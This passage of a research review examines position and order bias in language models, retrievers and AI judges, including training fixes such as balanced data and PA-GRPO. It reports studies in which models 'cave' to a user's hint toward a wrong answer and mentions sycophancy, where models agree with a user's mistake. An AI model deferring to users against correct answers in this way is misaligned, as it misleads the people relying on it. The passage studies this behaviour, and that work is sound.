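The newer *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports similar results for a family of open models tested on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models picked early options too often, but the effect was smaller in the instruction-tuned versions than in the base models, and in larger models than in smaller ones. The effect was no larger on ARC's difficult questions than on its easy ones, which counts against the explanation that the tuned models look less biased simply because they find the questions easier. The test doesn't separate position bias from label bias.

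Supervised training and reinforcement learning can also affect order bias differently. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training a model that scores pairs of written responses. After supervised fine-tuning, the model tended to give the second response the higher score. During reinforcement learning, the share of pairs on which it preferred the first response moved towards 50%. This is weaker evidence of reduced order bias than a low swap-flip rate, because a bias towards the first response on some pairs can cancel out a bias towards the second on others. The average also still varied from batch to batch.

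All of these comparisons suggest that post-training reduces order bias or leaves it unchanged, but post-training can make a model more sensitive to distance. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Repetition made the seven base models more confident in the right answer, by an amount that didn't depend on the distance. In six of the eight instruction-tuned models, the benefit shrank as the distance grew, though one of the six results was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

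This is a distance effect rather than an order bias, and it may come mostly from the earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit of repetition, and seven of the eight tuned models did worse with repetition than without it. The base models seem to have mostly reused an earlier answer, however far back it was. Tuned models did so less, especially over long distances.

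### Following a hint toward the wrong option

The most detailed comparison across training stages is in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Following the hint is not an order bias, because the hint changes the prompt's content, while an order test only rearranges it. The study is relevant because it tests whether post-training creates a bias or changes one already in the base model.

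Gupta and colleagues call a switch from the correct answer to the hinted one "caving". The caving rate normally counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. A second measure, susceptibility, is the rise in the hinted option's probability, so it also captures shifts too small to change the answer.

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. To find the heads responsible for caving, the researchers ran each question with and without the hint. They then reran it with the hint, replacing a head's output at the last token with its output from the run without the hint. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of the eight most important heads restored the correct answer in 69–92% of caving cases, across four kinds of hint. Replacing the outputs of eight random heads did so in at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B,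 the effect was spread over more heads, and replacing the outputs of the top eight restored the correct answer in 44% of cases.

If post-training had built caving into these heads, replacing their weights in a tuned model with the base model's should make it cave less. The researchers tried this with Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. The supervised version caved on 80% of a fixed set of questions with its own weights and on 81–82% with the base model's weights in these heads. The tuned values of the replaced weights are therefore not what makes the model cave. The result doesn't show that post-training leaves these heads unchanged, because the researchers replaced only some of each head's weights and the heads still received input from the tuned layers around them.

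### Why chat format can mislead

If the heads are already in base models, base models should cave too, but whether they appear to cave depends on the prompt format. Tuned models are normally given a chat template, which marks who is speaking, while base models have mostly learned from plain text. The table gives the caving rate in percent on questions that both versions answered correctly without the hint.

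| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat: base | Chat: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

In chat format, tuning seems to increase caving in four of the six models, including Llama, where it rises from zero to nearly half. In plain text, caving falls after tuning in three of those four, though the drop in Gemma-2-2B could be due to chance. Only OLMo-2-7B still shows an increase, which is not significant when the researchers read the answers from generated text.

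The four base models that look resistant in chat format answered only 11–16% of the questions correctly in that format without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Even those few may come from a habit such as always writing the same letter, which a hint would not change.

The same problem can distort an order test in either direction. A base model that guesses at random in chat format will have a position gap close to zero, while one that always writes "A" will have a gap of 100 points. Neither number shows how option order affects the model in a format it can handle. A fair comparison needs a format in which both versions can do the task, and should report accuracy along with the bias. The MPT-30B comparison looks sound by this standard. The base model was less accurate than the tuned one, but its accuracy varied with the answer's position, so it was evidently using the documents.

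Very little training is enough to make a base model cave to hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. On questions chosen because Meta's tuned version of the same model caves on them, the new models caved 86–94% of the time. The supervised version of Tulu-3-8B, trained on 939,000 examples, caved on 80%. Replacing the outputs of the same eight attention heads undid 54–73% of the new caving. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code raised the caving rate to 81–91%.

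Adding eight turns of ordinary dialogue to the prompt produced part of the same effect without training. It raised the base model's susceptibility from 6 to 14 percentage points on questions that the researchers had not selected for caving. With the same text but no chat roles, susceptibility was 4 points.

### What the last training stage changes

The final stage for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Gupta and colleagues compared each final model with the DPO checkpoint it came from, in 13 tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Susceptibility rose in 12 of the tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3. Reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so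 this result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between checkpoints. They ran the DPO checkpoint and the final model on the same prompt and recorded the attention weights in both. Then they ran one of them again with the other's attention weights in six middle layers, and with its own weights for everything else. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

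M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

where S_own is the checkpoint's normal susceptibility, S_other is the other checkpoint's and S_swapped is the result after the swap. If the two normally stand at 40% and 46%, an M of 0.7 means that the swap takes the first one to 44.2%. For hints like "I think the answer is B", M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. Most of the added susceptibility therefore depends on which tokens the middle layers draw on.

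Layers outside these six also matter. In Tulu, some random sets of layers had almost as large an effect, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the most important of the caving heads. In a second round, the researchers tested 20 random sets per model that excluded every layer known to be involved, and none moved as much as 30% of the difference. They planned that round after seeing the first results and used the same 50 to 60 questions per model.

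The name of a training stage does not reliably predict its effect. Meta's tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, made from the same base model as Tulu-3-8B, was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model. This gap is at least twice the increase in susceptibility from reinforcement learning in Tulu on the same two sets of questions. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options, another bias unrelated to order, mainly at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 32B Think did not, although it went through the same sequence of stages. The DPO data ranked chat responses for Instruct and reasoning for Think.

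### From hints back to order

The hint experiments show that a bias can be present in a base model, stay hidden in one prompt format, and grow during training that doesn't target it. Order bias could behave the same way, but the experiments don't show that it does, that it depends on the same heads, or that reinforcement learning strengthens it. In *Writing-Zero*, reinforcement learning coincided with a weaker average preference for one position. Outside multiple choice, the heads found by Gupta and colleagues explained only a small part even of sycophancy, the models' tendency to agree with a user's mistake.

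Hints also differ from order because a hint may be correct, so a remedy that makes a model ignore hints can also remove their benefit. When the researchers cut attention to the hint to a tenth of its original level in Gemma-2-2B, 75% of the added caving disappeared, but so did 76% of the benefit from correct hints. The order of interchangeable options carries no information about the answer, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it.

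Researchers could apply the attention swap directly to order bias. They would run a DPO checkpoint and its successor on questions with the correct option in each position, swap the two models' attention patterns, and measure whether the position gap moves with the patterns. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 already have the public checkpoints needed for this test.

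## Fine-tuning on where the evidence stands

An attention swap could locate an order bias inside a model, but it couldn't show whether further training removes it. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model on data that differ only in the position of the useful information tests this more cleanly than comparing released checkpoints. Yu and colleagues ran such a test on dense retrievers in May 2026, and other researchers have tried similar training on models that generate text.

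### Questions about one part of a document

A dense retriever represents the query and each document as separate vectors, then ranks the documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. It computes the document vectors in advance, before it receives the query, so one vector has to contain everything the retriever can later match in a document. A position bias arises when that vector reflects one part of the document more than the others.

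To control where the evidence stood, Yu and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into equal thirds (beginning, middle and end). GPT-4o-mini then wrote questions meant to be answerable from only one third. Many didn't meet this requirement, so the researchers scored each question against all three parts with three rerankers, models that read a query and a text together and are less sensitive to position than dense retrievers. They kept a question only if every reranker scored the intended part at least 0.3 above both others. About 481,000 of 2.9 million questions passed. In a separate check, a language model judged that 90% of the questions that passed could be answered only from the intended part.

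About 70% of the surviving questions concerned the beginning of an article, so training on all of them would have skewed the data toward beginnings. The researchers instead drew equal numbers from five ranges of document length. They trained each of eight models four times, on about 41,000 questions about beginnings, middles, ends or an even mix, and kept every other setting the same within each model.

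All eight models came to favour the position where the evidence stood in their training data. The scores are nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right document is nearer the top of the first ten results. With evidence at the beginning of a document, ModernBERT-large scored 0.778 after training on beginnings and 0.475 after training on ends. With evidence at the end, it scored 0.447 after training on beginnings and 0.743 after training on ends.

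Questions about endings may differ from questions about openings in ways other than position. The researchers therefore took 15,000 held-out questions and moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document, with the other two parts around it. The average score varied by 37.7 points between placements in ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings, and by 0.7 points in the version trained on the even mix. Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned only on English, also favoured the trained position in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

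A model can learn such a preference only if it can tell positions apart. When the researchers removed the position signals from BERT-base, it could still retrieve, but training on skewed data no longer made it favour either end of a document. With the signals in place, the data determined which end it favoured. TinyLlama-NoPE has no positional encoding, yet it learned to favour the end of a document when the training data was skewed that way. It gets indirect information about position from its causal mask and from taking the document's vector from the last token. The two-layer networks of Wu and colleagues never learned that skew without an encoding, perhaps because they were so small.

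### What balanced data achieves

The table gives the Position Sensitivity Index on SQuAD-PosQ, a benchmark that groups questions by where the answer stands in a short passage.

| Model | Trained on beginnings | Middles | Ends | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
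| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Yu and colleagues report that balanced data cut positional sensitivity by 56–87% across their benchmarks, compared with the most sensitive of three deliberately skewed versions of each model. Compared with the least sensitive version, the cut in this table is 39–76%. Neither figure measures how much bias balanced data would remove from an ordinary retriever, because the experiment has no version trained on ordinary data. The pretrained models can't serve as a baseline either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B scored below 0.05 at every position on a set of Korean questions.

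The balanced version had the highest average score in five of the eight models and was within 0.007 of the best in the other three, so the flatter curves did not come from making the retrievers worse everywhere. Some positional sensitivity remained, particularly in longer documents. On the *PosIR* benchmark, balanced Qwen3-0.6B had an index of 0.261.

Balanced training also lowered the average score on three standard benchmarks, from 0.393 for the versions trained on beginnings to 0.345 for the balanced versions. The gap was largest on FEVER, a fact-checking set whose evidence is mostly near the start of a document. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced versions scored higher. A developer who chooses a retriever by its average on such benchmarks may well choose the more biased one.

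### Which starting tendencies survive

Rankings followed the data in every model, but similarity scores did not. Yu and colleagues moved a relevant passage through ten positions in a web document and measured how similar the document's vector was to the query's each time. In five models the peak moved with the training data. The other three deviated:

- GPT-2-medium gave the highest similarity at the last position whether it had trained on beginnings, middles or ends. Only balanced training moved the peak, to the second position.
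- BERT-base peaked at the sixth position after training on ends.
- TinyLlama-NoPE peaked at the first position after training on middles.

The researchers attribute GPT-2-medium's result to a pre-existing tendency that fine-tuning did not fully redirect. This is plausible, but their measurement before fine-tuning gives it little support. When they compared each document's vector with the vectors of its ten segments, GPT-2-medium's profile was nearly flat. BERT-base started with a shallow U, which wouldn't predict a peak at the sixth position. It also accepts at most 512 tokens, so the late placements in a long web document may have been cut off. TinyLlama-NoPE started with a spike at the final segment, but its deviation is at the start of the document.

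So something in these three models resists the training data, but it isn't clear that this is the tendency they started with. The effect is also small. In GPT-2-medium trained on beginnings, similarity varied by less than 0.008 across the ten positions, and the same model's rankings strongly favoured early evidence.

Qwen3-0.6B is a clearer case of training overriding an initial bias toward the end of a document. Before fine-tuning, removing the last third of a document changed the document's vector by 0.102, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. After training on beginnings, removing the last third changed it by 0.029 and removing the first third by 0.257.

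### From retrievers to models that write

A retriever's bias can affect answers even when the model that writes them has no bias. Yu and colleagues paired each version of the Qwen3-0.6B retriever with the same generator, Qwen3-8B, and kept the prompt and passage order fixed. When the generator saw only the top-ranked passage, the sensitivity index of its answers was 0.448 with the worst skewed retriever and 0.104 with the balanced one. If the retriever missed the relevant passage, the generator usually couldn't compensate.

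Whether balanced data can change how a generator reads documents is a separate question. Each of the eight retrievers has at most 1.1 billion parameters and has to compress a document before it sees the query. A generator that gets the question after the documents can still use every token in them, and it is trained on a different objective.

Researchers have trained generators on evidence spread evenly across positions in the context since at least 2024. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) built long texts from 128-token segments and asked questions whose answers depended on segments at random positions, to teach the model that any position can hold crucial information. Their training set had 1.1 million examples about single segments and 300,000 that required combining several.

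Later methods need far less data because they use the model's own behaviour as the target. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer when the relevant document came first, the position where the model does well. They then moved the document and trained the model to assign the same probabilities as before to each token of that answer. A second term in the training objective protected the model's performance at the first position. The table shows Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on questions with 20 documents, by the position of the relevant document. The middle row shows a simpler method that trains the model to copy the recorded answers as text.

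| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| Copying the answers | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Matching the probabilities | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

The two methods closed the gap almost equally well, but copying did so mainly by losing 12 points at the first position. Matching the probabilities lost 3.7 points there and gained 7 to 12 points at each of the other four.

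The improvement carried over to longer prompts. After training on 20-document prompts, Mistral-7B's gap on 50-document prompts fell from 17.8 points to 3.0. With 30 documents, the gap fell from 8.1 to 3.4 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.0 to 3.8 in Qwen2.5-32B. Wang and colleagues also report gains for these two models on a second set of questions, but the scores before training are identical at six of the seven positions, which looks like a copying error.

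### Why ordinary training data can teach a bias

The closest counterpart to the retriever experiment appeared in November 2026. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out what a generator should learn about position from its fine-tuning data. Suppose exactly one document in the prompt holds the answer. For an ideal reader, the probability r_j that it is the document in slot j satisfies

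log r_j = log π(j) + log [F₁(x_j) / F₀,ⱼ(x_j)] + c

π(j) is how often the answer was in slot j during training. F₁(x_j) is how likely an answer document is to look like x_j, and F₀,ⱼ(x_j) is how likely a wrong document in slot j is to look like x_j. The constant c is the same for every slot.

If the answer is equally likely to be in any slot and the wrong documents are shuffled, position gives no information about which document contains the answer. But search engines put the most convincing wrong documents first, which makes position informative even when the answer's own slot is random. Suppose half of all answer documents look as convincing as a given document, compared with 20% of wrong documents in the first slot and 5% in the last. The ratio of answer documents' rate to wrong documents' rate is then 2.5 in the first slot and 10 in the last, so a good reader should give the same document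 four times as much weight in the last slot. Training on unshuffled search results therefore rewards a recency bias.

Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on prompts that differed only in their arrangement. Putting the hardest wrong documents first, or always placing the answer late, made the model relatively more accurate when the relevant document came near the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of the wrong documents shifted accuracy back towards earlier positions. When they trained on correct answers from the dataset, accuracy with the relevant document in first place was 62.2% after training with shuffled documents and 53.3% after training with documents in search order.

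Their full method trains the model on shuffled prompts, with targets taken from its own answers when it sees only the relevant document. It trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They tested it on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average and worst-position accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons. The spread in accuracy across positions fell significantly in nine, and in three the remaining differences between positions were not statistically significant.

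They also retrained Vicuna-7B with Wang and colleagues' method, and average accuracy rose by less than a point. But to keep the amount of training equal, they moved the document to only one new position per question, whereas Wang and colleagues found that four to six positions worked best.

### What stays behind in Vicuna-7B

Training removed the U-shape from Vicuna-7B's accuracy but barely narrowed the gap between its best and worst positions. On the final test questions, its accuracy at positions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 was 58.0, 49.1, 46.7, 48.2 and 58.0% before training, and 55.1, 57.0, 61.1, 64.5 and 65.7% after it. The average is nearly nine points higher, but the gap only fell from 11.3 points to 10.6, because accuracy now rises towards the last position.

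Ma and colleagues trace the slope to rotary encoding. The slope grew with prompt length and was absent with 10 documents and in a version of Vicuna-7B that accepts prompts four times as long. Shrinking the rotary distances among the documents flattened the curve. The same change made the original model's U deeper, so rotary distance had apparently been offsetting part of the preference for the start. Retraining with shorter distances between documents, but normal distances within each one, halved the spread in accuracy without changing the average.

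Twenty documents probably fill most of this model's 4,000-token window. Veseli and colleagues found the same kind of slope in other models when the input approached the window limit, so the remaining slope may be specific to nearly full windows rather than a general consequence of rotary encoding.

The researchers also looked at the 20 attention heads that draw most on the relevant document. They split each head's score for a document into a part that depends on its slot and a part that depends on its content. After fine-tuning, the ratio of the slot part to the content part fell from 1.15 to 0.72. Content therefore counted for more, but the extra attention that early tokens get from the causal mask was the same in every version of the model. More convincing wrong documents might therefore bring the bias back, though no one has tested this.

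### Failing to count from the end

Some failures that depend on position are not biases. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists and asked for an item by its place, such as the third from the start or the second from the end. Claude Opus 4.6, answering without reasoning, got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time. With lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found the right letter 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end, though it could report a list's length almost without error.

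The eighteenth of 20 letters is also the third from the end, so a model that finds it under one description but not the other lacks a skill, rather than having trouble with that part of the list. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model tags each item with its place from the start as it reads, which makes forward questions easy, while backward questions require it to subtract one position from another.

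When a model lacks a skill, a bias can determine its answers. Qwen3.5-4B's answers to questions that required counting backwards clustered on a few positions regardless of the question. A test that recorded only those answers would show a strong position bias, but removing that bias would not teach the model to count backwards.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on about 70,000 examples, most of them about counting backwards or counting from another item. They then tested the models on short Python expressions, which were not in the training data. These are Qwen3.5-4B's scores with a LoRA adapter.

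| Type of expression | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the start | 93 | 99 |
| Count from the end | 17 | 71 |
| Position given by arithmetic | 22 | 68 |
| Several steps in a row | 23 | 72 |
| One item gives the position of another | 6 | 44 |
| All | 32.2 | 70.8 |

Both directions improved, and the difference between them shrank from 76 points to 28. The exact figures may be unreliable, since a score of 17% isn't possible with the stated test size of 20 questions per type. Other models gained less. The much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose only from 43.8% to 52.6%. Qwen3.5-4B reached just 36.2% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but that run covered a fifth as much of the data.

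Written reasoning helped the larger model more than this training did, although on a different test. On letter lists, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63% to 94% when it could reason before answering. If the missing step is a subtraction, this gain makes sense, because the model can write out the list and count.

### When a model stops choosing early turns

Lack of skill and position bias are harder to separate in *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). It gave six models ten-turn dialogues in which two people from different countries come into conflict over a cultural value. The conflict starts at one of turns 3 to 8, and the model had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. Choosing randomly among those six turns would be right 16.7% of the time. The models were right 11.3–35.8% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose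 turn 3 in 82% of the dialogues.

The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how far the models' choices depended on the dialogue. It is 0 when the chosen turn is unrelated to the correct one and 1 when one fully determines the other. It was between 0.17 and 0.36 for five of the models and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the models were somewhat sensitive to where the conflict was, but a preference for early turns largely overrode this.

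Fine-tuning on 1,503 such dialogues raised accuracy from 32.7% to 98.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.0% to 96.9% in Gemma-2-9B and from 11.3% to 91.8% in Phi-3.5-mini. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training "effectively removes the early-turn positional bias". Their argument is that the fine-tuned models now choose each turn about as often as it is correct. (The shares they print can't be right as percentages of all dialogues, because six turns at 25–28% each add up to at least 150%.)

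Matching the overall distribution is weak evidence by itself. A model that picked a turn from 3 to 8 at random, regardless of the dialogue, would match an even distribution but be right only one time in six. Early and late errors could also cancel out in the totals, as opposite preferences could in *Writing-Zero*.

The high accuracy is much better evidence that the models use the content, but it doesn't show that training alone removed the bias. The original models read the whole dialogue and had to name a turn by number, which is close to a task that many models fail in *The Position Curse*. The fine-tuned models decided after each turn whether to speak or stay silent, so they never had to produce a number and couldn't see later turns. Part of the early preference may have disappeared because the format changed, and testing the original models turn by turn would show how much.

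The fine-tuned models may also rely on a narrow cue, because the prompts that produced the conflict turns required stock phrases, such as "live and let live", for some types of conflict. When Lee and colleagues withheld all dialogues involving China, Canada or Japan from training, accuracy on those dialogues was 84.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 79.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 39.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. Some of what the models learned therefore transferred to the withheld dialogues, though not much did in Phi-3.5-mini. Moving the same conflict to different turns, or removing it to see whether the models stay silent, would test more directly how they use position.

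Flat accuracy curves have a milder version of the same weakness. They require correct answers at every position, which random guessing can't produce, but each point on the curve is an average over questions. If a model answered half of its questions correctly only when the evidence came early and the other half only when it came late, its accuracy would be 50% in both places and its position gap would be zero. Measuring the share of questions whose answer changes when the evidence moves would reveal this dependence on position.

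## Training models to ignore the order of options and answers

Training can target order dependence directly by checking whether a model's choice stays the same when the order changes. Most training doesn't check this, because it treats each ordering as a separate example.

Suppose a judge model always picks the first of two answers, and the training data contain one pair in both orders. The judge is right on one example and wrong on the other. Ordinary training penalises the wrong verdict just as it would on an unrelated pair, and adds no penalty for the contradiction between the two verdicts. It still discourages contradictions indirectly, because a judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped must be wrong once. Ordinary training on both orders can therefore reduce an order bias, but only by making the judge more accurate.

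### Pooling the orderings

In March 2026, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, proposed a method that links the orderings. (The first author is not the Zheng of the 2023 study on multiple-choice questions.) Their method, PA-GRPO, modifies a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets a reward. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

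advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In standard GRPO, each group contains answers to a single prompt, which shows the options in one order. If a judge always picks the first option, its answers are all right in the group for one order and all wrong in the group for the reverse order. Every reward then equals its group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from either group.

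PA-GRPO puts all the orderings it uses for a question into one group. A judge sees both orders of a pair. For a question with four options, the researchers use five of the 24 possible orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA. The first four put each option in each position once, and the reversed order changes which option follows which. The model answers each version eight times, and the program converts each chosen letter back to the option it stood for.

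Each answer gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus small terms for length and format. It also gets a consistency reward of +1 or −1. For judges, the program pairs each answer in one order with an answer in the other, and both get +1 if they indicate the same content. For exam questions, an answer gets +1 if it matches the most common choice among all 40 answers.

The table shows a small example with four answers per order and omits the terms for length and format. X is a better answer than Y, and the judge tends to favour whichever comes first. Each "advantage" cell gives the value with X first, then with Y first.

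| Match | Choice, X first | Choice, Y first | Advantage, standard GRPO | Advantage, PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | +0.58, +1.73 | +1.41, +1.41 |
| 2 | X | Y | +0.58, −0.58 | 0, −1.41 |
| 3 | X | Y | +0.58, −0.58 | 0, −1.41 |
| 4 | Y | Y | −1.73, −0.58 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, the judge is right but inconsistent when X comes first, so its reward is 1 − 1 = 0. When Y comes first, it is wrong and inconsistent, so its reward is −2. The mean of all eight rewards is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 0 and −1.41. Standard GRPO reinforces the judge's correct choice in this row even though the judge reverses it after the swap. PA-GRPO reinforces only the choice of X that holds in both orders.

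The fourth row shows a drawback of PA-GRPO. When the judge picks the worse answer both times, standard GRPO discourages this, but PA-GRPO's reward for consistency cancels the penalty for being wrong.

For the judge that always picks the first slot, PA-GRPO gives advantages of +1 when X comes first and −1 when Y does. The consistency reward is −1 for every answer, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the signal comes entirely from pooling the two orders.

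Doubling the weight on consistency could train a model to repeat shared mistakes, but it did little harm to Llama-3.1-8B in practice. At the default weight, a wrong answer that agrees with the majority scores 0, the same as a right answer that disagrees with it. At twice that weight, the wrong answer would score +1 and the right one −1. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, the model's consistency was 88.6% with the doubled weight and 88.0% with the default, while its accuracy was 76.5% and 77.6%, respectively.

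### How much the pooling adds

For judges, consistency is the percentage of pairs on which the model chooses the same answer in both orders. The table shows it for MT-Bench and for JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs in which one answer is objectively more correct.

| Model | Test | Before training | Standard GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 25.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 34.8 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
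| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 56.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 45.5 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | MT-Bench | 83.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | JudgeBench | 62.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 62.8 points on MT-Bench, and standard GRPO alone produced 55.4 of them, or 88%. Standard GRPO benefited from training on the same reorderings, and only on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered inconsistently. Still, most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers in every order, and in Qwen3-32B the permutation-aware parts added only one point on either test.

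Even the 88% overstates the effect of training, because the starting score of 25.2% is for a model that answered immediately, while the final score is for one that reasoned first. With reasoning and no training, Llama-3.1-8B was already consistent on 68.2% of the pairs. If the standard GRPO model also reasoned, as its published transcripts suggest, then reasoning accounts for 43 of the 62.8 points, standard training for 12.4 and the permutation-aware parts for 7.4. However, training can also substitute for reasoning, since the PA-GRPO model was 85.5% consistent when it answered immediately.

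The pooled advantage and the consistency reward contributed about equally. On MT-Bench, adding only the reward to standard GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency from 80.6% to 83.1%, and adding only the pooled advantage raised it to 84.2%.

A model can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Llama-3.1-8B gave its most common answer in an average of 40.0% of the 24 possible option orders before training and 57.2% after. Its accuracy rose only from 27.3% to 32.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On many questions, the model had learned to choose the same wrong option more consistently.

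### Changing only the labels or only the order

An ordinary swap changes both an answer's position and its label. Zheng and colleagues (2026) also tested the trained Llama-3.1-8B on each change separately. In the label-only test, the answers stay in place and swap letters. In the order-only test, they swap places and keep their letters, so the list may start with B. The table gives consistency in percent.

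| Test | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |

Position bias made up most of what remained on JudgeBench. The result of 45.5% after training specifically against order effects is poor, because random picks would give about 50%.

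The PreferenceBench results are the best evidence that the model learned to handle the kind of reordering it was trained on rather than to ignore order and labels in general. A model that ignored both order and labels would do equally well in all three columns, but this one lost more than 20 points when only one of the two changed.

The training method leaves room for such a result. Suppose that a judge's choice between X and Y depends on

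log(odds of picking X over Y) = q ± p ± l

where q is how much better X is, p is the judge's preference for the first slot and l is its preference for the letter A. Each sign is plus when X has the favoured slot or letter and minus when it doesn't. In the training format, the first answer is always A, so the two signs always match and only the sum p + l affects the verdict. Training can remove the effect by making p and l zero, or by making them cancel. A judge with p = 1 and l = −1 would look unbiased in every training example. If X then moved to second place but kept the letter A, the log-odds would drop by 2, which divides the odds by about 7.

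Nobody has checked whether this happened in Llama-3.1-8B. The model may also handle an answer list that starts with B badly because such lists are unusual. The researchers didn't run the separate tests on the untrained model, so the results can't show how much each bias shrank. Shuffling letters and positions independently during training would rule out the cancellation.

One JudgeBench figure is doubtful. A judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half of the inconsistent share. With both changes, that limit is 32.4 + 20.9 = 53.3%, but the reported accuracy is 57.1%. The label-only and order-only scores are consistent with this limit.

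### Rewarding a verdict only when it holds

Meta trained its J1 family of judges on 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one was known (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, *J1*, 2025). For chat prompts, the worse answer was a model's response to a distorted version of the request, and for maths problems it was an incorrect solution. Both orders of each pair went into the same training batch, and under the consistency reward the judge earned 1 only if it was right in both. Unlike PA-GRPO, this reward gives a judge no credit for choosing the wrong answer both times.

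The researchers also trained a pointwise judge, which sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. They rewarded it when it gave the better answer of a pair the higher score. The order of two answers can't affect such a judge, but the judge can give both the same score and so fail to choose.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs, and JudgeBench, which has 350. "Unstable" is the percentage of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers or, for pointwise judges, the two scores tie. "Right" is the percentage on which the judge picks the better answer in both orders or, for pointwise judges, gives it the higher score.

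| Judge | PPE unstable | PPE right | JudgeBench unstable | JudgeBench right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sees both answers | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
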